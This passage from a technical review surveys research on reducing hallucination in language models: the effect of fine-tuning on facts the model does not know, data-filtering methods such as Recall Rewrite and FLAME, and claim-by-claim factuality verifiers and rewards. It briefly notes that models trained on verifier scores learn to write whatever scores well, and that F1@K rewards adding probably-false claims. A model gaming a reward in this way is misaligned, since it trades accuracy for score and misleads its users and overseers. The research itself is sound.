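| HighlyKnown | Always right | Any | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Sometimes right | Any | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Never right | Sometimes right | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | 36% |

Gekhman and colleagues then built training sets of equal size but with different proportions of Unknown questions, and trained for up to 50 passes through the data. The model learned the Unknown examples much more slowly than the rest. Accuracy on separate test questions usually peaked after 5 to 10 passes, when the model had learned most of the known examples and few of the Unknown ones. At that point the Unknown examples had done almost no harm, since leaving them out of the training set gave nearly the same accuracy. With further training, accuracy fell, and it fell more when the set contained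 more Unknown examples. A simple formula fits the whole pattern well:

$$\text{Accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{kn}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unk}}}{|D|}$$

Here |D| is the size of the training set, and N_kn and N_unk are the numbers of known and Unknown examples that the model has learned so far. If half of the set is Unknown, learning that half should lower accuracy by 8.3 × 0.5, or about four points. In the experiment, accuracy with such a set fell from a peak of 43.0% to 38.8% after 50 passes. The harm also extended to question types absent from the training set, but it was less than half as large there.

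After 50 passes, a model trained only on Unknown examples got 56% of the HighlyKnown test questions right, down from 96% at its peak. Gekhman and colleagues think the model learns to give answers that have no basis in its knowledge. That explains invented answers to hard questions, but it doesn't obviously explain why a model loses answers that it used to give every time. Becker and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Kaplan, Gekhman and others that instead attributes the loss to interference, in which new facts disturb the storage of old ones. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes earlier, consistent work in which learning a new fact made its answer more probable even in unrelated contexts. Interference and the learned habit of giving baseless answers could both contribute.

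The best training examples were questions that the model could answer only some of the time. Training on these MaybeKnown questions gave 43.6% accuracy, compared with 40.5% for training on HighlyKnown questions alone, because it taught the model to retrieve facts that it recalled unreliably. A filter that keeps only facts the model knows with certainty would remove these examples.

Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to the Unknown half of a training set with "I don't know". The model then answered only 59% of the test questions, but its accuracy on those was 62%, up from 43% when it answered every question. Across all test questions, correct answers fell from 43% to about 36% and wrong answers from 57% to about 22%. Accuracy also stopped falling with longer training.

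The study tested only one model on short questions, and most of the harm came from training for longer than a careful developer would. Even so, Llama 3's developers made sure that same year that their instruction-tuning examples matched what the model had learned in pre-training.

### What the model says when it doesn't know

The experiments above show that unfamiliar examples reduce accuracy, but not which wrong answers the model will give. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, propose that the model falls back on a "blind guess", the single response pattern that would have served best across all the unfamiliar training examples:

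$$g^{*} = \arg\min_{g} \sum_{i \in U} \ell(g, t_i)$$

Here U is the set of unfamiliar examples, t_i is the target for example i, ℓ is the training loss, and g is a probability distribution over answers. The guess is blind because g is the same for every question. In SFT, g is the distribution of answers in the unfamiliar examples. If those examples are the birth years of nineteenth-century scientists, the blind guess is a nineteenth-century year, which is why a made-up year for Varnesse looks plausible.

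Kang and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B with multiple-choice questions. They split the right answers to unfamiliar training questions evenly between B and C, and the right answers to familiar ones evenly among all four letters. As test questions became less familiar, the model's predictions moved towards half B and half C.

They repeated the test on trivia questions, giving the unfamiliar examples the answer "I don't know". The model then abstained more often as questions became less familiar. When they instead gave that answer to the same number of randomly chosen examples, the model abstained at about the same rate on easy and hard questions. So the number of refusals in the data matters less than whether they are paired with questions the model can't answer.

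The same thing happened with reinforcement learning. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when wrong answers and abstentions both carried a three-point penalty, and it abstained when abstaining carried no penalty. Reward models also have a default score for unfamiliar answers. When all the answers to unfamiliar questions in one reward model's training data were correct, it scored unfamiliar answers as correct, including false ones.

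### Estimating what a model knows

No one can list the facts stored in a model's weights, so every method has to infer them from how the model behaves.

Repeated sampling is the most direct approach. Its "Unknown" label is reliable, since the model got at most about 3% of Unknown test questions right even after fine-tuning. The "WeaklyKnown" label is less convincing. Suppose a model never learned when Varnesse was born, and its answers are spread evenly over fifty plausible years. In 160 answers at temperature 0.5, it will give the correct year, 1871, about three times by luck, and the question will count as WeaklyKnown. Sampling also takes a lot of compute. Gekhman and colleagues needed more than 15 million model runs to label their questions.

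A method that takes less compute is to show the model an answer and ask how likely it is to be right. Gekhman and colleagues found this less accurate than their own categories. When both methods labeled about the same share of questions as unknown, the fine-tuned model correctly answered many more of the questions this method had labeled unknown than of those labeled unknown by their categories.

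Token probabilities also take little extra compute, because the model already produces them. *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) introduces UNIT, a method that uses claim-conditioned probability, the likelihood that the model assigns to a claim given its context. One version of UNIT removes the improbable claims from an example answer. Another keeps the full answer and teaches the model to follow it with a statement of what it is unsure about. That second version did not differ significantly from ordinary instruction tuning in truthfulness or helpfulness. This makes sense because the model gives the same kind of answer as before and only adds a warning. Becker and colleagues object that token probability depends on how a sentence is worded and where the claim comes in it, as well as on whether the model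 knows the fact.

The third approach is to turn a claim into several questions and see whether the model gives the same fact each time. It works on long answers, where one paragraph can mix things the model knows with things it doesn't.

### Recall Rewrite, step by step

Becker and colleagues built their main method, Recall Rewrite, on these probing questions. They started with 3,467 English instructions and human answers from the Open Assistant dataset, and used a stronger model, gpt-5-mini, as a teacher to edit the answers. The model that they wanted to train was Qwen3-4B, starting from its base version. The method has six steps:

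1. The teacher splits the human answer into claims. It sets aside those that need no factual knowledge, such as opinions and points already in the user's request, and these always stay in the answer.
2. For each remaining claim, the teacher writes five differently worded questions.
3. The base model answers each question twice, at temperature 0.5.
4. The teacher marks each of the ten answers as supporting the claim, contradicting it or unrelated to it.
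5. The claim counts as known if at least two of the five questions got a supporting answer and no more than two got a contradicting one.
6. The teacher rewrites the human answer without the unknown claims. If too little is left, it replaces the whole answer with a refusal.

The rule in step 5 requires support from two questions because a single question may give the answer away. It allows two questions with contradictions because some questions are ambiguous and have more than one right answer.

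One instruction asked for the capital of Poland in 1640. The human answer was Warsaw, and it added that Warsaw became the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth in 1596. All five questions about the added claim asked for both the city and the year. Seven of the ten answers supported the claim, and the other three named Lwów, Kraków and Lublin, each in reply to a different question. All five questions therefore had at least one supporting answer, more than the first condition required, but three had a contradicting answer, one more than allowed. The teacher removed the claim, although nine of the ten answers had the year right. A nearly identical claim, that the capital moved from Kraków to Warsaw in 1596, passed with four supporting answers and no contradictions because its questions happened to mention Kraków.

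In a more clear-cut case, a human answer correctly said that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. All ten of the model's answers said 27%, which is dark matter's share of all mass and energy. The teacher deleted the sentence from the human answer and left the rest unchanged. Recall Rewrite removes claims that the model doesn't reliably recall, whether or not they are true, so a false claim would stay in if the annotator and the model both believed it.

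Across the dataset, 79% of the claims that needed factual knowledge counted as known. The average answer shrank from 18.5 claims to 16.5, and 302 answers became refusals. The method sometimes keeps claims it should remove and removes claims it should keep, but the wrongly removed claims are easier to find. About 5% of the removed claims had support from at least six of the ten answers, and 19% had no contradicting answer at all. Some of the refusals were clearly wrong. One replaced the answer to a logic puzzle about pizza, even though the method had removed none of that answer's claims. The whole process cost about $44 in fees for the teacher model, which is cheap for 3,467 examples, but the fees would add up over the much larger datasets that developers normally use.

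### What Recall Rewrite achieved

Becker and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-4B on the original answers and another on the rewritten ones. They asked both models to write about 500 real-world entities from the WildHalu benchmark and 500 people with Wikipedia pages, and checked the claims with an automatic verifier. Factual precision was 76.6% on WildHalu and 36.0% on the biographies with ordinary SFT, and 84.2% and 56.2% with Recall Rewrite.

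With Recall Rewrite, biographies became more precise, but refusals rose from 4 to 252 out of 500 and the number of supported claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561. On the 248 people that both models wrote about, ordinary SFT averaged 14.7 true and 15.6 false claims per biography, a precision of about 49%, and Recall Rewrite averaged 10.3 true and 8.0 false, or about 56%. So roughly 8 points of the 20-point gain in precision came from more accurate biographies, and the other 12 came from refusing to write about people the model knows little about. On WildHalu, where Recall Rewrite refused only 55 entities, about 5 of the 8 points came from more accurate answers.

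Recall Rewrite's refusals were mostly sensible. Of the 252 people it refused to describe, ordinary SFT wrote biographies of 248, and in 224 of those, fewer than 40% of the claims were true. Ordinary SFT described the Danish archer Maja Jager as a Swedish singer who had competed in Eurovision, and 21 of the 22 claims that the verifier checked were false. Based on the published figures, its biographies of the refused people contained about 5,100 false claims and 1,400 true ones, so most readers would probably be better off with the refusals. Recall Rewrite made more unnecessary refusals on WildHalu. For example, it refused to describe the blood thinner Lovenox, about which ordinary SFT had made 21 claims, all correct.

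Recall Rewrite did not make the remaining guesses more accurate. When asked about Glaceon, a Pokémon, the model trained with Recall Rewrite gave it wings and the wrong type, and got 15 claims wrong and 6 right. The model trained with ordinary SFT got 4 wrong and 15 right, though most of its description was also invented.

To test whether unknown claims were the cause, Becker and colleagues varied their share in the training answers while keeping the prompts and the number of refusals the same. Biography precision was 52% with only known claims, about 40% with half known and half unknown, and 39% with only unknown claims. The training answers also got shorter as the share of known claims fell, which could account for part of the difference, but this is still the best evidence that the problem exists in ordinary instruction data. Unlike in Gekhman and colleagues' results, the harm did not grow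 steadily with the share of unknown facts, and it appeared after only five passes through the data. That may be because long answers give a model many more chances to guess.

All three training sets contained the same 302 refusals, but the models trained on them refused to write 214, 13 and 4 biographies. This fits the finding of Kang and colleagues that refusals have to match the gaps in the model's knowledge. When the other answers contain many things the model doesn't know, it learns very little from the refusals.

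The number of refusals in the training data also matters. When Becker and colleagues kept only 100 refusals in a separate test, the model refused 66 biographies instead of 252, and its precision on the biographies was 44%, compared with 56% in the main result. Filtering claims therefore probably doesn't explain most of the gain in the main result.

In the same comparison on a second model, OLMo 3 7B, precision rose from 78% to 83% on WildHalu and from 37% to 47% on biographies. The official version of that model, which had also been through preference optimization and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, reached 52% on biographies. Recall Rewrite therefore doesn't replace these later stages of training, and no one has yet shown whether combining it with them improves precision further.

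### Training on the model's own answers

A simpler way to keep unfamiliar facts out of the fine-tuning data is to let the model write its own examples. FLAME takes this approach, which Lin and colleagues arrived at through a pilot study on biographies with Llama 2 7B. Giving the model retrieved documents raised the factual precision of its biographies from 39% to 55%. But fine-tuning on those more accurate biographies produced a model with 36% precision when it worked without documents, slightly worse than the 38% from fine-tuning on biographies it had written unaided.

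DPO made the difference much larger. Precision fell to 24% when the retrieval-based biographies were the preferred answers and the unaided ones were the rejected answers, even though the retrieval-based biographies were more accurate. The average number of errors per biography rose to 35, compared with 22 for the pre-trained model. When both answers came from the unaided model and a fact-checker picked the better one, precision rose to 42%.

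This is why FLAME takes both its SFT examples and its factual preference pairs from the model's own answers. In the SFT stage, the model writes ten answers to each factual instruction after seeing five similar instructions with human answers. In the DPO stage, Lin and colleagues discard a factual pair if one answer is much more helpful than the other, so that the model doesn't learn to give up helpfulness for accuracy.

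With ordinary SFT and DPO, Llama 2 70B had 42.3% precision on biographies. Changing only SFT raised this to 46.3%, changing only DPO raised it to 44.9%, and changing both raised it to 47.9%. The pre-trained model, given a few example biographies in its prompt, scored 53.1%. FLAME therefore recovered part of the precision lost in fine-tuning, but the model was still less precise than before fine-tuning.

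Becker and colleagues rebuilt FLAME's SFT stage for Qwen3-4B and compared it with the other methods on the same instructions. They also tested their own method, Evidence Rewrite. Like FLAME, it starts with an answer from the base model. It then asks the model to expand on that answer, checks each claim against Wikipedia, and has a stronger model write a new answer from the supported claims. The UNIT row shows the version of UNIT that deletes improbable claims.

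| | Precision, WildHalu | Precision, biographies | Supported claims, biographies | Refusals, biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 76.6% | 36.0% | 5,061 | 4 |
| FLAME (SFT stage) | 73.0% | 34.0% | 5,066 | 6 |
| UNIT | 81.2% | 45.1% | 5,043 | 3 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 80.1% | 42.3% | 3,663 | 6 |
| Recall Rewrite | 84.2% | 56.2% | 2,561 | 252 |
| Official Qwen3-4B Instruct | 85.9% | 60.5% | 6,100 | 243 |

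FLAME did slightly worse than ordinary SFT, probably mainly because it treats everything the base model writes as something the model knows. When a base model writes about Varnesse, it hallucinates too, and FLAME uses those hallucinations as training targets. FLAME also discards the human answer, including any facts in it that the model knew but didn't mention. Evidence Rewrite's results support this explanation, since checking the model's own answers before training on them raised precision above that of ordinary SFT.

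The comparison isn't entirely fair to FLAME. Becker and colleagues left out its DPO stage, and a model with 4 billion parameters probably makes more mistakes when generating its own training data than the 70-billion-parameter model that Lin and colleagues used. But the original results for the SFT stage were also mixed. That stage improved precision by about five points on biographies but made almost no difference on FAVA, a more varied set of factual questions (54.2% against 54.4%).

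UNIT appears to offer the best tradeoff in the table, raising biography precision by nine points while losing almost no supported claims. It also matched Recall Rewrite on biographies when Becker and colleagues limited Recall Rewrite to 100 training refusals. UNIT is probably the better starting point for a developer who wants a model that still attempts most questions, while Recall Rewrite suits one who would rather the model refuse than invent an answer.

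Evidence Rewrite has its own flaw, because a claim can be true without the model knowing it. If the base model guesses 1871 for Varnesse and the guess happens to match Wikipedia, it goes into the training data as if the model knew it.

### When the knowledge is missing

None of these methods adds facts to the model. Gekhman and colleagues showed that models learn new facts slowly during SFT and get worse at recalling old ones as they do, so developers who want the model to know more have to go back to pre-training or let it look things up.

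Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PretrainRL*, take the first route. They argue that a common fact can crowd out a rare one. In their example, a corpus states that Brand A's shoes are red a thousand times more often than it states that Brand B's shoes are blue, so the model learns to follow "shoes are" with "red" whatever the brand. The rare fact may still be in the weights. When they asked a model what Yungay is the capital of, the right answer, Yungay Province, ranked 29th among its candidates, with a probability of about 10⁻³².

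Their method looks for these strong wrong answers and trains against them. For each type of question, it collects the answers that the model most often gives, and uses them as the rejected answers in DPO, with the true answer as the preferred one. DPO alone tends to push down the wrong answer without raising a true answer that starts out so improbable, so the method adds the ordinary next-token loss on the correct text:

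$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PretrainRL}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CT}}$$

The second term is the loss for continued training, and λ sets its weight. On PopQA, a benchmark of questions about mostly obscure entities, the method raised the base version of Qwen3-4B from 13% to 38% correct. Continued training alone raised it to 30%, and DPO alone lowered it to 10%. The 14-billion-parameter version rose from 19% to 63%. The method also worked on instruction-tuned models, but less well.

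These results are weaker evidence about hallucination than they look, because the training facts came from the same benchmarks as the test questions. The gains show that the method can teach a model a given list of facts, but not that the model will guess less about anything else. The model also lost less than half a point on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and fell from 72% to 66% on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks. Liu and colleagues consider the overall decline negligible, and compare it with an SFT run in which the model's score on school mathematics fell from 84% to below 1%. A drop that large suggests that something was wrong with the SFT run, so it isn't a useful baseline.

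More fundamentally, someone has to decide which facts to add. A developer can add the capitals of Peruvian provinces, but no list will cover every obscure botanist a user might ask about, and facts that change after training will go out of date. For these, the model needs to retrieve documents when it answers, and its training should include retrieved documents too. In the pilot study by Lin and colleagues, training on retrieval-based biographies made the model less factual because it learned to write as if it had documents and then had to answer without them.

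## Checking answers claim by claim to produce a score

FLAME trains a model to prefer the more accurate of the biographies it writes, so it needs a program to compare their accuracy. A program can grade the answer to a short question by comparing it with a stored answer, but a biography has no stored answer, and most biographies are partly right and partly wrong.

For *FActScore* (2023), Min, Krishna and colleagues paid people to check biographies written by three commercial systems. The systems averaged between 26 and 41 separate pieces of information per biography, and 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. Marking such answers right or wrong as a whole would be of very little use to a developer. If each claim is 80% likely to be true, independently of the others, an answer with 20 claims is entirely true about 1% of the time. A model that improved from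 40% to 80% true claims would therefore still score zero on almost every answer of that length. A middle grade of "partly right" is subjective, so raters may not agree on when to use it.

The usual solution is a verifier that splits the answer into atomic claims, each containing one checkable piece of information, and checks them one by one.

### From a biography to a list of verdicts

Suppose a model writes this about Varnesse, the invented lichenologist:

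> Odile Varnesse (1874–1940) was a Belgian lichenologist. She studied botany in Ghent and later gave her collection of 3,000 specimens to the herbarium there. It is a treasure. She never married.

The verifier first splits the text into claims. The opening sentence contains four: her birth year, death year, nationality and profession. The verifier then drops "It is a treasure", because evidence can't settle an opinion. Without this step, the verifier would probably find no evidence for the sentence and count it against the model.

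Next, the verifier replaces pronouns and other references with what they refer to, so that each claim makes sense on its own. "She never married" is useless as a search query, and "the herbarium there" has to become "the herbarium in Ghent". *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) combines these steps. Its extracting model reads one sentence at a time, along with up to three sentences before it and one after it, and writes out only the checkable claims.

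The verifier then retrieves evidence. VeriScore uses the claim as a Google query and keeps the title, link and snippet of up to ten results. Finally, a language model compares the claim with the evidence. The claim is supported if the evidence backs every part and contradicts none. It is contradicted if the evidence contradicts some part without also supporting it, and inconclusive if the evidence neither supports nor contradicts some part, or does both.

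| Claim | Evidence (invented) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Varnesse was born in 1874 | Gives 1871 | Contradicted |
| Varnesse died in 1940 | Gives 1940 | Supported |
| Varnesse was Belgian | Agrees | Supported |
| Varnesse was a lichenologist | Agrees | Supported |
| Varnesse studied botany in Ghent | Agrees | Supported |
| Varnesse gave her collection to the herbarium in Ghent | Agrees | Supported |
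| Varnesse's collection had 3,000 specimens | Mentions the collection but not its size | Inconclusive |
| Varnesse never married | None found | Inconclusive |

Five of the eight claims are supported. VeriScore merges the other two verdicts, contradicted and inconclusive, into "unsupported", so an unsupported claim may still be true. Varnesse, for example, may never have married. When Song and colleagues had people label 320 claims against search results, 55% were supported, 3% were contradicted and 42% were inconclusive. They looked further into 15 of the inconclusive claims. Reading the full web pages settled one, two were too vague to check, and extra searching on the other 12 turned up only weak evidence against one. So an "unsupported" verdict usually means the verifier found no evidence. A model trained on such verdicts would learn to avoid true claims that are hard to look up as well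 as false ones.

The score also depends on how finely the verifier splits the text. VeriScore defines a claim as a single event or state with all its necessary modifiers, so it might keep the gift of 3,000 specimens to the herbarium as one claim. The unconfirmed number would make the whole claim unsupported, and the biography would score four out of seven. Finer splitting can raise the score. If the verifier also listed "Varnesse was a person" and "Varnesse was a scientist", the biography would score seven out of ten. Real extractors do this, and one that Song and colleagues tested produced the claim "Longwood House is a place."

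Some statements can't be split without losing their meaning. One example from Song and colleagues is the claim that a 1968 championship victory solidified Chuck Norris's reputation as a martial artist. A verifier could confirm both the victory and the reputation without checking whether the victory strengthened the reputation.

### Precision, recall and F1@K

Let T be the number of claims in an answer and S the number that the evidence supports. The three standard scores are

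$$P = \frac{S}{T}, \qquad R_K = \min\left(1, \frac{S}{K}\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P + R_K}$$

where F1@K is zero if no claim is supported. P is factual precision. On precision alone, a biography consisting of "Varnesse was Belgian" would get full marks, so recall at K measures whether the answer contains enough. K is the number of supported claims that earns full recall. An answer with 25 claims, of which 15 are supported, has a precision of 0.60. If K is 20, its recall is 0.75 and its F1@K is 0.67.

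No one can list everything that a good biography should mention, so K is a convention. Song and colleagues set it to the median number of claims in the answers of all the models they tested, which gave 32 for one set of detailed factual questions and 11 for everyday chat requests. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the median number of supported claims, which gives a lower K. The choice can change the score a great deal. In *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark paper, GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 with K at 64 and 66.4 with K at 178. The recall formula also varies. *FACTALIGN* (Huang and Chen, 2024) counts all claims towards recall, not only the supported ones, so false claims make an answer look more complete. In the example above, recall would be 1 and F1@K would be 0.75.

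F1@K encourages guessing even with the standard formula. While S is below K, the score equals 2S/(T + K), so adding a claim raises it on average if the claim's chance of being supported exceeds S/(T + K), which is half the current score. That threshold is one in three in the example, so the model can gain by adding a claim that is probably false. Once S passes K, the chance has to exceed the current precision.

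F1@K can also penalize short answers. On FreshQA, a set of questions that mostly need short answers, 75% of GPT-4o's claims were supported, compared with 73% for Claude 3 Haiku. Haiku still scored higher, because K was 4 and GPT-4o made only 3.4 claims per answer on average.

### How FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore differ

FActScore established the method in 2023, for biographies of people with Wikipedia pages. It checks claims against Wikipedia, so a claim can say "she" without naming the person, as long as the checker is given the right article. It assumes that nobody would dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), which presents an open-source version, lists the same assumptions. They are reasonable for biographies but not for, say, the causes of a war.

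*Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which extends the method to open topics and uses Google Search to check claims. SAFE reuses FActScore's splitting prompt, rewrites each claim so that it stands alone, and discards claims that a language model considers irrelevant to the question. In *EAVer*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) count up to 13 calls per relevant claim, five of them searches. Checking the eight claims about Varnesse could therefore take 104 calls.

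VeriScore also uses Google, but it leaves out unverifiable statements when extracting claims and has no separate rewriting or relevance steps.

| | FActScore | SAFE | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims extracted | Everything | Everything | Only verifiable claims |
| References such as "she" | Left unresolved | Resolved in a separate step | Resolved during extraction |
| Evidence | Wikipedia | Google, up to five searches per claim | Google, one search per claim |
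| Irrelevant claims | Separate label in the human version, no check in the automatic one | Discarded before checking | No check |
| Refusals | Left out of the average | Score zero on F1@K | Score zero on F1@K |
| Main score | Precision | F1@K | F1@K |

A score can leave refusals out or count them as zero, and neither method ranks a refusal above a false answer. In the study by Min and colleagues, ChatGPT declined to write 14% of the biographies, and its score of 58% covers only the rest. They therefore recommend publishing the abstention rate and the number of claims alongside the score. F1@K gives a refusal zero, the same as an entirely false biography.

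Irrelevant claims are also hard to score. In Min and colleagues' human evaluation, the published percentages add up only if irrelevant claims stayed in the denominator, so they lowered the score. The automatic version checks only whether a claim is true, so a true but irrelevant claim raises the score. SAFE's relevance check addresses this but can remove relevant claims. When Song and colleagues ran it on five texts with 211 claims, it discarded 11% of the claims, and 58% of those were relevant. For example, it removed a castle's construction dates from an answer about beautifully decorated castles. The sample is small and the testers had a rival tool, but removing the dates was clearly a mistake. Leaving the check out, however, inflates precision, as Amatya and colleagues found in 2026.

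Song and colleagues also asked three people to compare claim lists from SAFE and VeriScore, and the raters chose VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgments. This result is less decisive than it seems because the raters had to pick the list with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content, which is what VeriScore was designed to produce, and the comparison left out SAFE's relevance check.

### Agreement with people

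Annotators don't always agree on how to label a claim. In Min and colleagues' study, pairs of annotators gave the same label to between 88% and 96% of claims, depending on which system wrote the biographies. In Song and colleagues' study, all three annotators agreed on 82% of 50 claims. An automatic verifier is unlikely to match human labels much more often than that.

Min and colleagues report that their automatic FActScore comes within two points of the human one, but this compares average scores. The best version of the verifier differed from system to system, and the one that was almost exact for ChatGPT scored PerplexityAI ten points too low. A verifier can also come close to the human average by guessing. People found 42.5% of InstructGPT's claims and 58.3% of ChatGPT's supported, so flipping a coin for every claim would have come within about eight points of the human score for both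 systems.

Zheng and colleagues tested verifiers claim by claim on FaStFact-Bench, a set of answers with human-labeled claims. Besides the three tools above, they tested *VeriFastScore* (2025), a faster successor to VeriScore that uses one fine-tuned model to extract and judge claims together. They also tested their own verifier, EAVer, an 8-billion-parameter model that groups related claims, searches only when its confidence is low, and reuses what it finds. Macro-F1 in the table averages the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims, so a verifier can't score well by accepting every claim.

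| Verifier | Searches per answer | Macro-F1 | Unsupported claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 36 | 65 | 47% |
| SAFE | 107 | 62 | 66% |
| VeriScore | 19 | 61 | 50% |
| VeriFastScore | 16 | 65 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 without search | 0 | 72 | 42% |
| EAVer | 3 | 74 | 36% |

Even the best verifiers accepted more than a third of the unsupported claims. The comparison somewhat favors EAVer, since its developers ran it. It also scores only claims whose wording roughly matches the human list, and relatively few of FActScore's claims did. A large modern model relying on its memory still beat all four older pipelines on macro-F1, so newer judges may matter more than elaborate searching.

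OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a grader that the company used on its own products. The grader, a language model with web access, extracted and judged claims from answers to prompts typical of ChatGPT use. People who independently judged the same claims agreed with the grader on 75% of them. OpenAI reviewed the disagreements and found that the grader tended to correctly catch more errors than the people had.

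That suggests the people were an imperfect standard, but 75% agreement is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the claims were true. If people accept 90% of claims, a grader that accepts everything will agree with them 90% of the time. OpenAI describes this grader as a tool for evaluation, not as a training reward.

### Choosing a verifier for training

Verifiers that are good enough for evaluation can be far too slow or expensive for training. A small reinforcement learning run might use 100 updates, each with 16 answers to each of three questions, for a total of 4,800 answers. Human checking cost Min and colleagues $4 per biography. Song and colleagues paid $1,038 to check 400 answers with GPT-4 models, and at that rate checking the run's answers would cost about $12,500. The original VeriScore takes about two minutes per answer, or 160 hours for the run if it checks one answer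 at a time.

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, which introduced the FactGRPO method, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) cut the checking time to under five seconds per answer, mainly by checking claims in parallel. They kept Google Search and used Llama 3.3 70B as both extractor and judge. They used the original VeriScore for the final evaluation, partly to show that their model had not just learned to score well with one judge. This is a useful precaution, but the two versions share a design and so probably make many of the same mistakes.

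Huang and Chen replaced Google with a fixed copy of Wikipedia from December 2021, which is cheaper and gives the developer full control over the evidence. Their verifier's counts of supported and unsupported claims correlated with SAFE's at 0.93 and 0.82, but this doesn't show that the two agree on individual claims. The choice of evidence source can also shift scores considerably, and a fixed corpus can't confirm recent facts. *HalluLens* suggests using live search to test current knowledge and a static source to test whether a model departs from its training data.

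The judge's errors matter more in training than in evaluation. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT judged individual claims better than a 7-billion-parameter model combined with a second check, but most of its errors were accepting unsupported claims. The smaller system accepted some unsupported claims and rejected some supported ones, so its errors largely canceled out in the average. Training rewards each answer separately, and the errors don't cancel out within a single answer. A small judge would also be of little use without evidence, since Qwen3-8B accepted about 90% of unsupported claims in Zheng and colleagues' test when it had no search tool.

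The developer also has to decide how much text each score covers. Chen and colleagues give the whole answer one number, which doesn't identify the wrong claims. Huang and Chen also label each sentence, counting it as desirable only if the evidence supports all of its claims. In the Varnesse biography, the opening sentence would be undesirable because of the birth year, even though its other three claims are supported. Scoring sentences locates errors more precisely than scoring the whole answer, but it still penalizes true claims that share a sentence with a false one.

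### Rewards without a live search

A developer can also do all the searching before training begins, as Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) do with KLCF, the method in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*. The base model first answers a large set of questions, and a 72-billion-parameter judge checks the claims in those answers against Wikipedia. The supported claims on each question, minus duplicates and trivia, become a checklist of things the base model can say correctly. The supported and refuted claims together serve as training data for a small truthfulness model, which estimates how likely a claim is to be true and doesn't need to look anything up.

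During training, a language model marks each item on the checklist as consistent with the new answer, contradicted by it or missing from it. Recall is the consistent share of all the items, precision is the consistent share of the items that the answer addresses, and the checklist reward is

$$R_{\text{checklist}} = \tfrac{1}{3}\,R_{\text{recall}} + \tfrac{2}{3}\,R_{\text{precision}}$$

Suppose the checklist for Varnesse has eight items, and the biography matches five, gets her birth year wrong and leaves out two. Its recall is 5/8, its precision is 5/6 and its checklist reward is 0.76. Claims outside the checklist, such as the 3,000 specimens, don't affect this reward, so KLCF adds the truthfulness model's average estimate over all the claims in the answer.

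Li and colleagues describe the reward as free of external knowledge, but this is true only during training, because they used Wikipedia to choose what went into the checklist and the truthfulness model's examples. The design suits training a model to express what it has already learned. The truthfulness model is a weaker check because it relies on memory, like the model it scores. It also never trains on claims that Wikipedia neither supports nor refutes, which would include most claims about someone like Varnesse.

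*Beyond Math and Code* (Fan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) introduces CorVer, a method whose signal takes much less computation. Like FSPO, it gives each sentence its own reward, known as a process reward. A model with half a billion parameters picks out the subject and object of the sentence, and an index counts how often their words occur close together in a fixed copy of Wikipedia. The reward is −0.2 for a count of zero, −0.1 for 1 to 4, 0 for 5 to 19, and 0.1 for 20 or more. Sentences without a usable pair get no reward or penalty. CorVer combines these rewards with a larger, conventional reward for a correct final answer.

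Fan and colleagues checked 700 sentences by hand and found that 24% were correct when the count was zero and 81% when it was at least 20. The counts are therefore a useful signal of correctness, but they are often wrong. They don't reflect how the subject and object are related, so "Varnesse taught Claes" and "Claes taught Varnesse" would get the same reward. Rare facts also have low counts, so if Wikipedia mentions Varnesse and Ghent together only twice, a true sentence about her studies there loses 0.1 points.

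CorVer was faster and more accurate than the alternatives in Fan and colleagues' tests. Averaged over two Qwen3 models and five sets of factual questions, it reached 35.5% accuracy after less than two hours of training on one GPU. FSPO, which scores reasoning sentences against Wikipedia passages, reached 32.0% after ten hours. CorVer also beat the unmodified model in all 30 combinations of six models and five question sets, although the reward for correct answers could account for some of that. Most of the questions ask for short answers, so it's unclear whether counts would work as a reward for a whole biography. CorVer also penalizes a refusal as much as a wrong answer.

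## Rewarding accurate long answers

A verifier can score one biography of Varnesse as more accurate than another, but a developer has to turn those scores into a training signal to change the model. Offline training uses DPO or KTO on stored answers, while online training uses the score of each new answer as a reinforcement learning reward.

Either way, the model learns to write whatever scores well, so much of the research has tried to make the score harder to exploit.

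### Ranking sampled answers with DPO

The simplest offline method is to sample several answers to the same question, run the verifier on each, and train the model to prefer the more precise answers. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues introduced this method, usually called FactTune, in *Fine-tuning language models for factuality* (2024). They used FActScore to choose the training pairs and improved the accuracy of a model's biographies. FLAME later extended the idea to general instructions.

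The choice of pairs matters a great deal. Suppose a model writes four biographies of Varnesse:

| | Claims | Supported | Factual precision | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 9 | 75% | 150 words |
| B | 20 | 10 | 50% | 240 words |
| C | 11 | 5 | 45% | 145 words |
| D | 3 | 3 | 100% | 35 words |

D and C differ most in precision, but their most obvious difference is length, and a model trained on many such pairs would learn to write 35-word answers. Chen and colleagues, who tested DPO while developing FactGRPO, therefore accepted a pair only if the answers differed by more than 10 points in precision and by no more than 10% in length. Under that rule, the only usable pair is A and C, with A preferred. They sampled ten answers to each of about 4,000 questions and kept 3,700 pairs.

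The DPO loss for one pair is

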